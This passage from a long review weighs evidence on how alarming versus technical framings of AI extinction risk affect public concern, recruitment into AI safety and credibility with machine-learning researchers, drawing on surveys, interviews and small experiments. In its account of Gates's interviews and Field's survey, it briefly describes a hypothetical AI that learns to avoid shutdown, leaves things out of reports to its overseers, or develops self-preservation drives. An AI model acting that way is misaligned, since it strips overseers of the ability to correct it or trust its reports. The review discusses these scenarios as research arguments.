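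Soares was the speaker and had co-written both the book and the study, and the audience knew which answer he hoped for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some respondents may have felt pressure to give it. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the 89 who answered both are a friendlier group than the original audience. Kestin and Soares also did not follow up with anyone later, when the effect might have worn off.

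Even so, the result for beginners is believable. After about an hour of discussion, nine of the 15 people with a little prior knowledge thought catastrophe more likely, and none thought it less likely. They also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The extreme claim doesn't appear to have put these people off. But no second audience heard the same argument without the alarming title, so we can't tell from the poll whether the drama helped.

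### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics, including researchers who study bias and misinformation, argue that warnings about existential risk distract people from harm that AI is already doing. If these critics are right, dramatic accounts gain supporters for AI safety but draw attention away from current harm, which gives other AI researchers a good reason to resent AI safety.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely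 those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. In the second, they lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop was not quite statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

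This is good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't displace readers' other worries about AI. The critics could still be right about newspapers or funders, because a grant committee can't spend the same money twice. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

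The headlines also did not make extinction people's main concern. Participants still rated present harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them. Stronger language might have had more effect. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that what each group read would differ in content but not in style. This suited their question, but it means the experiments tested the effect of reading about extinction without much of the drama that popular accounts add.

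### What Americans think of AI scientists

Repeated warnings might also change what the public thinks of AI researchers. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using a nationally representative panel. Respondents rated each group from one to five, with higher scores being more favourable, on 13 items such as competence and honesty about mistakes.

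AI scientists got the lowest ratings overall. In February 2025, Americans rated their trustworthiness at 2.97, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. Climate scientists had scored 3.62 in late 2023. The gap in competence ratings was much smaller (3.65 compared with 3.91), so Americans seem to doubt AI scientists' judgement and motives more than their ability.

The lowest score of all was the 2.33 AI scientists received for unintended consequences, compared with 2.85 for scientists in general. Walter and colleagues name this worry as the main reason for AI scientists' poor overall rating. But this worry is probably only part of the explanation, because the gap in trustworthiness was slightly larger, and AI scientists also scored badly on whether they share the respondent's values.

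The study does not connect any of this to accounts of catastrophe. A respondent who worried about unintended consequences could have been thinking of lost jobs, fake videos or the end of the world. People's choice of news outlets and their political ideology together accounted for only about 7% of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 38% for scientists in general. That counts against the idea that a few alarmist outlets are turning their audiences against AI scientists. It doesn't rule out an effect from alarming stories that appeared in every outlet, because the survey recorded which outlets people used but not what they read there about AI.

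Ratings of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, although many more people were using AI by then. Liberals and conservatives also differed less about AI scientists than about scientists in general, by 0.28 points on the overall scale compared with 0.85. In *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summary of the study, Walter said that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

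Low trust in AI scientists could help or hinder alignment researchers. People who distrust the builders of AI may be more willing to listen to warnings about them. But most people probably don't distinguish alignment researchers from other AI scientists, in which case they will distrust both.

### Messages meant to get people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would best move Americans to act. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they want public pressure for stronger regulation of AI. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no motive to play down the danger. But they already believed that campaigns should focus on everyday harms, and they present the results as support for that strategy.

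In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. For each question, respondents saw four messages at random and chose the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. A message scored well if respondents often chose it as the most compelling and seldom as the least, and a score of zero meant that the two choices were equally common.

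Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Trippenbach's team also found that a message's theme mattered more than the tactic used to present it. This suggests that campaigners can't reach the general public just by describing extinction more calmly or more vividly.

The scoring method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people eager to sign a petition, or if none had any effect. Respondents also didn't sign or send anything. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could lower its average. This happened to mental health, where people disliked a message about an AI therapist that made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore".

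Trippenbach's team suggests that extinction messages are weak because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The team concedes that it has no direct evidence of these mechanisms in the case of AI. It also acknowledges that the AI safety community itself is an exception. "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger," the team writes, and it concludes that people like themselves are unusual.

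That exception matters for recruitment, because a small research field can grow quickly with a few hundred very committed people, whereas a campaign for regulation needs millions of mildly interested ones. If a book had 100,000 readers and one in 10,000 became an alignment researcher, it would add ten people to a small field, yet a sample of 1,063 readers would probably include none of them. The message test therefore gives some reason to doubt that talk of extinction will produce a mass movement, but almost no information about whether it produces researchers. Such talk may also do less badly with people of student age. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

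There is less evidence about real action. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a 2026 protest against AI companies in San Francisco whose crowd would have fitted into a couple of train carriages, even though protests are popular there and hostility to those companies was growing. In April somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about death and the existential risks of AI. One arrest can't show that writing about extinction leads to violence, but if such writing most strongly affects a few unusual readers, some of its effects may be unwelcome.

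### How people in the field say they got there

The best evidence on careers comes from asking people in the field what brought them in. In 2023, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them an open-ended question about the four most important influences on their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post by one of its staff, 25% named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. Effective altruism conferences came next, at 12%.

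Yudkowsky's writing was the most popular written influence, named by 11% of respondents. Four percent named Bostrom's writing, and 4% named the writing of Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*. All three have written at length about human extinction. Together they received 61 mentions, so at most 19% of respondents named any of them. Two percent named an online course on AI safety.

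The earlier version of the survey, in 2020, had similar results. Eli Rose, who ran it for Open Philanthropy, received answers from up to 217 people, most of them involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future. Asked about their few largest influences, respondents gave about 40% of the credit to organisations, about 30% to conversations with particular people, 15% to books, blogs and other content, and 10% to groups and discussion forums. Still, the works of Yudkowsky and Bostrom each seemed to have mattered about as much as some organisations.

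Warnings about doom probably don't account for all of Yudkowsky's 11%, since he has also written essays on how to reason and a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. Neel Nanda, who now leads research at Google DeepMind, read the fan fiction at 14 and discovered effective altruism through it. At university he still thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. He changed course after a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships.

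The figures could also understate the influence of books, since a book may start a process that other people finish. In 2015, somebody gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He took degrees in machine learning to prepare for safety work, and later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Gabriel Wu, now an alignment researcher at OpenAI, received *The Precipice* when he started at Harvard and joined a small group that met weekly to discuss existential risk. When the post's author asked them what had mattered most, neither mentioned the book. Hobbhahn named grants, a training programme and people he looked up to, and Wu mainly credited the students who had encouraged him to apply for things.

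The author admits to some cherry-picking in choosing these stories, but they suggest how a popular account and a personal contact may work together. The book makes the subject seem important, and then somebody has to show the reader that there are jobs in it. Most of the people in these stories were students, but Richard Smalley, whom Drexler's book drew into nanotechnology, was already an established chemist and needed no such help.

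Interest also has to turn into research. MATS, the programme that Hobbhahn attended, pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that 68% of the former participants who responded to a survey had published alignment research during or since the programme. Of those who answered, 78% thought it possible or probable that they wouldn't have published without the programme. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, so the 68% figure is weak evidence of how many produced work that a computer science department would count.

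The organisations that ran these surveys all had an interest in the results. Coefficient Giving asked about programmes it had funded and found some respondents through them, and seeing its name on the survey may have reminded people of those programmes. Its staff member acknowledges this and adds that the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. They therefore can't show the effect of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey as evidence that the field would have grown much less without active recruitment, although it also credits the surge of interest that followed advanced language models. A student who changed course in 2023 may not know whether a book or ChatGPT influenced them.

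The surveys also lack a comparison group, which is a more basic problem. They count people who read Bostrom and joined the field, but not those who read him and went into other work, and they can't show who would have joined anyway. Measuring a book's effect would require giving it to a random half of a large group of students and comparing the two halves' careers years later.

The surveys also leave out people the same books drove away. Rose describes the 2020 data as primarily about success stories, and expects it to reveal little about anyone wholly repelled. Even among those who stayed, organisations and writings connected with the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, tended to attract negative comments more often than others did. Someone who disliked these writings enough to give up on the subject, as a sceptical computer scientist might, would never have received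 an invitation to the survey.

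## How AI researchers respond to different arguments for the risk

Only two published studies appear to have given AI researchers different accounts of the risk and compared their reactions. They are the most direct evidence on whether framing affects the subject's credibility with academics, but they are small, with about 28 participants in one and 87 who continued past the reading in the other. Interviews and informal conversations with several hundred more researchers help to explain the reactions, but were not designed to compare framings.

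### Eight introductions and 28 readers

For the earlier study, a pilot called *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns randomly chose researchers who had papers in 2021 at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences. About 28 of them worked through eight introductions to AI safety, which Gates and Burns expected to take three and a half hours. They rated each from one to seven for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

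Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, contributed the opening posts of a blog series, "More Is Different for AI", which contrasts how engineers and philosophers think about future systems. Gates contributed a talk on what AI researchers had said about the risk in interviews. Sam Bowman, who studies language models, explained why colleagues should engage with safety, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, answered common arguments about alignment. The material also included a short 2014 essay, "Of Myths and Moonshine", by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and a survey of alignment research by Paul Christiano. Ajeya Cotra argued that alignment could be hard with modern methods. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk called "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI".

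The table gives each introduction's position on the three scales. Equal numbers mean that Gates and Burns put the introductions on the same level.

| Introduction | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bowman | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Schulman | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Russell | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Christiano | 4 | – | 4 |
| Cotra | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Carlsmith | 5 | 3 | 5 |

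Gates and Burns ranked Steinhardt first when they combined the scales, followed by Gates and Bowman, then Schulman and Russell, and finally Cotra and Carlsmith. In written comments, researchers often asked to hear from people who work on AI and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, an emphasis on fear and a focus on existential risk, and wanted writers to be "realistic" rather than "speculative".

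The exact order is uncertain. In the raw data, Steinhardt's average rating for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, where four is neutral, and each average had a standard error of 0.2. A reader of the study calculated that a gap at least this big would occur 29% of the time even if researchers liked the two equally. That calculation treats the ratings as coming from two separate groups, but the same people rated both, so comparing each person's two scores might be a more sensitive test. Gates and Burns published no significance tests for the ranking as a whole.

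Everyone also received the introductions in the same order, with Russell and Bowman first, then Steinhardt, then Carlsmith and Cotra. Researchers therefore read the two most direct arguments for existential risk just after the blog posts they liked best, and anyone who found those posts refreshing may have judged the arguments more harshly.

### Manner, claim and author

The best-liked introduction barely mentions extinction, and the excerpt that researchers read makes no explicit claim about existential risk. Cotra and Carlsmith are probably the most direct about it, and they came last. The ranking could mean that researchers respond well to a technical style, or that they prefer articles that leave out the part they disagree with. Several readers of the study made this objection, which is serious because an article on another subject could have ranked first on these scales.

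Gates's own talk is the best hint in the pilot that presentation matters even when the subject is extinction, though it is only one talk. It deals with alignment and existential risk throughout, yet came second. Researchers knew that Gates was running the study and may have been polite, although Gates thought they seemed quite happy to criticise. The talk also covers what other machine-learning researchers think, including their objections, so a listener can enjoy it and learn from it without accepting that the danger is real.

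The writers' reputations could also explain much of the ranking, because Gates and Burns left the names on the pieces. Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell all had standing in machine learning, while Cotra and Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy and had no comparable record in the field. One reader suggested putting the famous researchers' names on Cotra's essay to see whether its scores rose. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but lacked the time, money and access to researchers to test it. Status can't be the whole explanation, since Gates did well without being an AI researcher. Christiano, who helped to develop the standard method of training AI systems on human ratings, finished in the lower half.

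Researchers can also like an introduction without being persuaded by it. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a field of research and why some people fear catastrophe. Gates and Burns didn't ask how much each introduction had changed anyone's mind, so the guess is untested.

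### Persuasion or candour

Gates and Burns thought the unpopular introductions were great, but concluded that material admired within effective altruism may not work on machine-learning researchers. They wanted more short technical primers by machine-learning researchers for their colleagues, and more lists of problems that a newcomer could start on immediately.

This led commenters to debate whether people should choose arguments for their effect. One defended gentle introductions because you can influence what people spend time thinking about, even if you can't decide what they conclude. A researcher who begins with Steinhardt's posts might be more open to the argument about extinction a year later, or might reach it independently. The same commenter was willing to have sceptics use this method in return.

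An opponent found the idea frightening because a technique for winning agreement works about as well for false conclusions as for true ones, so its success isn't evidence that the conclusion is right. The opponent also doubted that anyone convinced by arguments chosen this way would ever do useful alignment research. When another commenter replied that there might be too little time left to be strict about truth, people who had defended the gentle approach rejected that too. They wanted only to choose the tone, topic and order of true statements.

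Gentle introductions may also lead people to the wrong work, because a researcher who never hears about extinction might join the field and choose problems that have little to do with preventing it. A different commenter objected that the whole discussion assumed the arguments were correct and only needed to be presented better. Many machine-learning researchers seemed to know the basic case already but not believe it, and this commenter wanted someone to find out why.

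Much of the disagreement disappears if an author starts with a point that researchers can check and then states the full conclusion openly. An author who believes that AI will probably kill everyone but writes only about robustness is a harder case, because a professor who later discovers this view may feel tricked and trust the next technical paper less. Neither of the two studies measured this loss of trust, which could outweigh a small gain in ratings.

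### Field's four readings

Field ran the only randomised comparison, with a larger group. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published at NeurIPS. Others were doctoral students in machine learning, and most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the project. About 10% (111 people) responded, and two-thirds of them were academics.

Respondents rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale. Each person then received one of four short readings at random and rated the statements again. They also said how plausible and convincing they found the reading.

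- Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", the essay from the pilot, in which a respected expert summarises the alignment problem.
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", the essay that alarmed nanotechnologists in 2000.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future.
- A news article from Wired about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentions neither existential risk nor artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the baseline.

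Russell's essay got the best ratings. Respondents became slightly more concerned about AI risk after the readings, but the changes were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between the four groups. Field nevertheless observes that expert-backed arguments generally did better than alarmist scenarios or the news article. This pattern fits the view that drama reduces credibility, but the data are also compatible with no difference at all.

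Russell's essay did well partly because of the texts it was compared with. In the pilot, it tied for third place in liking, behind texts by Steinhardt and Gates that Field's respondents weren't given. The four texts also differ in almost every respect. Russell is a famous AI researcher writing about AI, while Joy wrote about 25 years ago, mostly about other technologies. Aschenbrenner makes specific predictions about the next few years, which gives critics more to dispute.

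Field quotes four answers to a question about what respondents found most implausible or problematic in their reading. One respondent complained about both evidence and presentation: "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Two others objected to the reasoning. One wrote that the authors "extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints", and the other compared a forecast based on growing computing power with Ray Kurzweil's books. A calmer version of the same forecast would presumably have irritated both of them just as much. The fourth respondent was annoyed that the United States was restricting AI while its enemies caught up. Field selected these answers, so they can't show how common each objection was.

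### How small an effect the study could find

Only 87 people got past the reading, which leaves about 22 for each text. Their answers to the nine statements typically had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The smallest true difference between two texts that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, is roughly

2.8 × 1.2 × √(2/22) ≈ 1.0 point.

The 2.8 comes from the two chosen standards, and the square root reflects the size of the two groups. One point on a five-point scale is the difference between "neutral" and "agree". An excerpt that takes less than five minutes to read would have to be extraordinarily persuasive to move a group of experts that far.

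Asking the same questions before and after the reading removes many of the differences that already existed between people. If each person's two answers correlate at 0.8, which is plausible for questions asked minutes apart, the smallest detectable difference falls to about 0.6 points. That is still large compared with the effect in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, where headlines about extinction moved members of the public by about a quarter of a point. Comparing all four texts with each other on nine statements raises the detectable difference again, because running many tests requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

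Field suggests that the lack of change in opinion supports the existence of "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews" that resist persuasion. The study is too small to support that conclusion, because the results could easily have looked the same if the readings had shifted opinion by half a point in opposite directions. Dropouts may also have skewed the results, since someone who found Aschenbrenner ridiculous might well have quit the study.

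Field's other results offer better support for the worldviews. People who thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that humans could always switch off a misbehaving system. People who thought that advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Two researchers with such different ideas of AI could read the same calm paragraph about loss of control and disagree about whether it described anything real.

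### Sceptics and the safety literature

Field also attributes scepticism to unfamiliarity with safety concepts. A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 63% for instrumental convergence (the idea that self-preservation serves almost any goal), and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed).

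Field's abstract and discussion section overstate this ignorance by giving 21% as the share of experts who "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or knew a fair amount about it. Since 63% had at most heard of it, the other 37% knew at least a little, and some of the 63% had heard of it too.

Specialist vocabulary is also a hard test of what people know. More than 40% of the same respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation or Markov random fields, which are standard in university machine-learning courses. People can hold an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, although most hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence".

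Respondents who knew the safety literature worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that people could always just turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the rest, though the 15% figure comes from only about 25 people. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field's sample also includes safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risk because that's their job. There were probably seven of them in those comparisons, since the group's average ratings are all multiples of a seventh. People who are already worried also have a reason to read about alignment, so worry could lead to familiarity as well as the other way round.

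Still, Field suggests that experts may be rejecting a cartoon version of the danger. Public discussion often presents it along the lines of the *Terminator* films, while the technical literature reaches few people even within AI. Asked about the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the belief that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in "many movies". Another complained that people assume all the warnings are about today's language models. These comments fit Field's explanation, but none of the reported results cover where respondents first encountered the idea, so they can't show that films or popular books put anyone off.

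### Gates's interviews

Gates had already interviewed 97 researchers in February and March 2022, asking them at length what they thought of the arguments. Nearly all were chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. About two-thirds worked in academia, and doctoral students were the largest group. Eleven of the interviews are public in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, along with the approximate script.

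Gates asked each researcher to imagine an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people and not run out of money. The first argument was that such a system would not do exactly what its designers intended, because nobody knows how to turn human values into a mathematical objective, and that this is dangerous. The second was that the system might learn to avoid being shut down, or to leave things out of its reports to the humans who approve its plans, because this would help it reach its goal. This framing presents a serious claim mildly, since it doesn't mention dates or mass death and the researcher can interrupt.

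Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the interview. Of the 91 who responded to the second, 55 accepted it. These totals are generous because they include anyone who ever called the argument valid, and at least 18 people both accepted and rejected the first one. The person who did most of the classification also knew what the study was about.

The common objections were about the substance of the arguments. Some researchers expected ordinary testing to catch the problem before release. Others said that nobody would design such a bad objective, that humans have alignment problems too, or that human oversight would stop a system from resisting shutdown. Seventeen thought misuse was the bigger danger. Researchers could have raised all of these objections without having read an alarming popular book about AI, so a change of tone wouldn't answer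 them.

The interviews are also some evidence against Field's theory that sceptics mainly lack familiarity. Only 41% of the researchers Gates interviewed had heard of AI alignment, and those who had were only slightly more likely to accept the first argument. Of the 55 who accepted it, 30 had not heard the term. This suggests that a plain description can win at least provisional agreement from computer scientists with no background in the subject.

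Gates emailed most of the researchers about five months later, and 82 replied. Half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. A lasting effect could include becoming more sceptical, and people who had rejected the first argument were more likely to report one. None of the 13 people who had said during the interview that they might be interested in working on long-term safety reported doing anything new in their work. Everyone who did report a change had either said no or given no clear answer.

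All this happened before ChatGPT. Researchers who thought AGI would never arrive usually thought so because they couldn't see how the systems of early 2022 would lead to it. They have much less reason to say that about the systems of late 2026.

### Hobbhahn's conversations

The clearest testimony that alarm puts academics off comes from *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022). Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Germany, who later founded Apollo Research, describes between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students, ranging from short chats at poster sessions to invited talks.

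Hobbhahn reports that most people "really dislike alarmist attitudes" and took him less seriously when he began with existential risk. They were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding why a neural network does what it does. He compares their reaction to existential risk with his own scepticism when somebody says that fertiliser runoff or nuclear power plants will end civilisation, since he can't think of a detailed way that would happen. An academic who has never heard how AI might cause extinction is in the same position, and may decide that the speaker wants attention.

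On this account, a claim that sounds absurd as an opening line can sound reasonable after half an hour on how training goes wrong. Many of Hobbhahn's conversations did reach existential risk this way. He also thought that a version admitting how uncertain experts are was clearly more persuasive than "We're all gonna die". But the two versions differ in stated certainty as well as tone, and a scientist who thinks the evidence is weak should find the less certain one more credible. One reader replied that if introductions leave out extinction, academics will go on thinking that AI safety is about self-driving cars.

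Academics also had concerns unrelated to rhetoric. They told Hobbhahn that safety research might be hard to publish and that colleagues might not take it seriously. Even people who agreed that the problem was big rarely changed what they worked on, and some only wanted to relabel their existing research as safety. Academics tended to ignore blog posts but read papers, even ones that no journal had reviewed. Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive, though he spoke to only a handful of professors. Gates's interviews suggest the opposite about seniority, because researchers who accepted both arguments had notably higher h-indexes, a measure of how much a person has published and how often others cite it.

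These are one person's impressions, and Hobbhahn didn't assign his opening lines at random. He stopped leading with extinction at about the same time as he gained experience and language models became more impressive, and he says any of these changes could explain why the conversations got easier. In a later note, he added that lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society had been much more receptive, and that the idea of building something smarter than us without knowing how to control it was "quite intuitively scary". Fear may work better on those audiences than on academics, although AI had also advanced by then, which may explain some of the difference.

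Patient conversation is popular with the people who agree to it. Arkose, a small non-profit, held one-to-one calls with 311 machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, and reported that 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. However, in an earlier funding appeal, Arkose said that only 52% returned the feedback form. If about half of the professionals never answered, the share known to have benefited is closer to 40%. Arkose also had no comparison group that received a more dramatic call.

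### A test that would separate author, tone and claim

More recent studies have mostly looked at other audiences. The ten self-described experts in the Harvard poll by Kestin and Soares all heard the same talk, and they may not have been AI researchers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a useful method. Members of the public answered questions, read a packet of articles and answered again. Four of the packets described one of two kinds of AI system in either human-like or neutral language. A fifth, called "Doomsday", stressed severe dangers to society, to test whether a single reading session could change views at all. Field's experiment needed a similar check, because without one a null result could mean either that framing doesn't matter or that the study couldn't have detected its effect.

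An adequate test on AI researchers would independently vary a text's claim, tone and author. The claim could be either that training may give a system an unintended objective, or that such a system could cause human extinction. The tone could be sober or alarmed, with the same evidence and the same stated probability in both versions. The author could be a machine-learning professor or a writer from outside the field. To avoid deceiving anyone, a professor and an outside writer could jointly approve all the texts, and each reader would see only one of their names. Each of the eight combinations would have several different texts, so that one badly written paragraph would not skew the result.

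This design needs fewer people because every reader contributes to all three comparisons. To detect a difference of a quarter of a point, assuming the same spread of answers as in Field's study and a correlation of 0.8 between the answers before and after, about 260 people would be enough to measure the average effect of tone. Testing whether an alarmed tone harms the extinction claim more than the technical one would take about four times as many, or roughly 1,040, because that compares two differences. If 8% of the people invited got past the reading, as in Field's study, the larger sample would require about 13,000 invitations, which is feasible given the size of the main conferences.

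Asking researchers whether they agree with a statement about AGI doesn't directly measure academic credibility. A better survey would ask whether they would supervise a thesis on AI risk or hire someone who worked on it, and would test whether they accept an invitation to a real workshop. A companion experiment could send reviewers the same technical paper with one of two opening paragraphs, one motivated by extinction and the other by reliability, and compare their scores. Invitations to take part in the research should not mention catastrophe, because the researchers most tired of the topic would be the most likely to ignore them.

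## What surveys of AI researchers show about the standing of catastrophic risk

Field's experiment ended with 87 readers, but surveys have reached thousands of AI researchers since 2012. These surveys can show whether researchers came to take catastrophic risk more or less seriously as public alarm grew, though not why.

### Estimates from 2012 to 2023

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of 170 people from 2012 and 2013. The respondents were attendees of conferences on the theory of AI and on human-level AI, members of a Greek AI association, and some of the hundred most cited AI authors. On average, they gave an 18% chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad" for humanity, meaning an existential catastrophe. But people who attend a conference on human-level AI already take the idea seriously. The most cited authors gave a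 lower average of 8%, and only 29 of them answered.

The longest series of comparable surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace led the surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, contacting researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with those from 2016. Respondents had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% probability among five possible outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked much the same question in 2019.

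| Fieldwork | Respondents | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 | Mean 18% |
| 2016, Grace's first wave | 352 | Median 5% |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 524 | Median 2% |
| 2022, Grace and colleagues | 738 | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | Median 5%, mean 9% |

In Grace's surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of disaster stayed at 5% for seven years. It did not change even in the October 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two famous open letters about the dangers of AI. Respondents had clearly noticed the technology, because the year by which they gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047.

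However, the median can stay at 5% even when many respondents change their minds, because people answer in round numbers. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% probability fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, a drop that chance alone is very unlikely to produce. The drop coincided with the loudest public alarm up to then, so it is the best sign in these data that alarm put researchers off.

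Dropouts could also explain the fall. In 2022 only 559 of the 738 respondents answered this question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. In the extreme case, where everyone who quit in 2022 would have put the chance below 10%, the true share at 10% or above was about 36% that year, and there was no fall. A weaker tendency for sceptics to quit would still account for part of it. The 2023 survey also covered four more publication venues, although respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave answers similar to everyone else's.

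In 2023 each respondent also received one of three more direct questions. The plainest, which Kestin and Soares later adapted for their Harvard audience, was how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers.

Another 661 people estimated the probability that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or something as bad. Their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so extinction from it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Grace's team assigned the questions at random, so this looks like a framing effect on AI researchers themselves, in which naming a mechanism makes the outcome seem more likely. But the difference in medians exaggerates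 the effect. The share who gave at least 10% was 51% for the loss-of-control question and 47% for the question that didn't mention loss of control, a gap that could be chance. Few people give answers between 5% and 10%, so a slight shift in responses can move the median from one to the other.

### Safety as a subject for research

Risk estimates are only loosely connected with academic credibility. A professor who puts the risk at 1% might gladly hire an alignment researcher, while one who puts it at 20% might think that research on it is hopeless. Some of the other questions in Grace's survey relate more directly to credibility.

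In 2016, 49% of respondents said that society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did, rising to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Almost all of the rise therefore came before ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023. The surveys defined safety research broadly, as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so someone who cared only about reliable medical software could have answered "more". The rise therefore shows growing support for safety research in general, and some of that support may have nothing to do with extinction.

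The team also summarised for respondents the argument in Stuart Russell's 2014 essay, which Gates and Field used in their studies. Russell argued that an advanced AI system will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 41% of respondents called this a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today, although those in 2022 and 2023 rated it as more urgent than those in 2016 had. Similarly, Hobbhahn met academics who agreed that alignment mattered but carried on with their own research.

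Grace's team came closest to measuring irritation with popular accounts when it asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", little changed from 59% in 2022 after a year of intense publicity. A researcher could give either answer, believing that most people got their fears from films, and still take Russell's problem seriously. The question also didn't specify whose concerns it meant, so some respondents may have been thinking of alignment researchers and others of their own relatives.

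Researchers' estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome varied little with seniority. This counts against Hobbhahn's impression that professors and postdocs were the most dismissive, though professors may be more willing to give a 5% estimate in an anonymous survey than to agree with a doctoral student in person.

### The UCL survey of 2024

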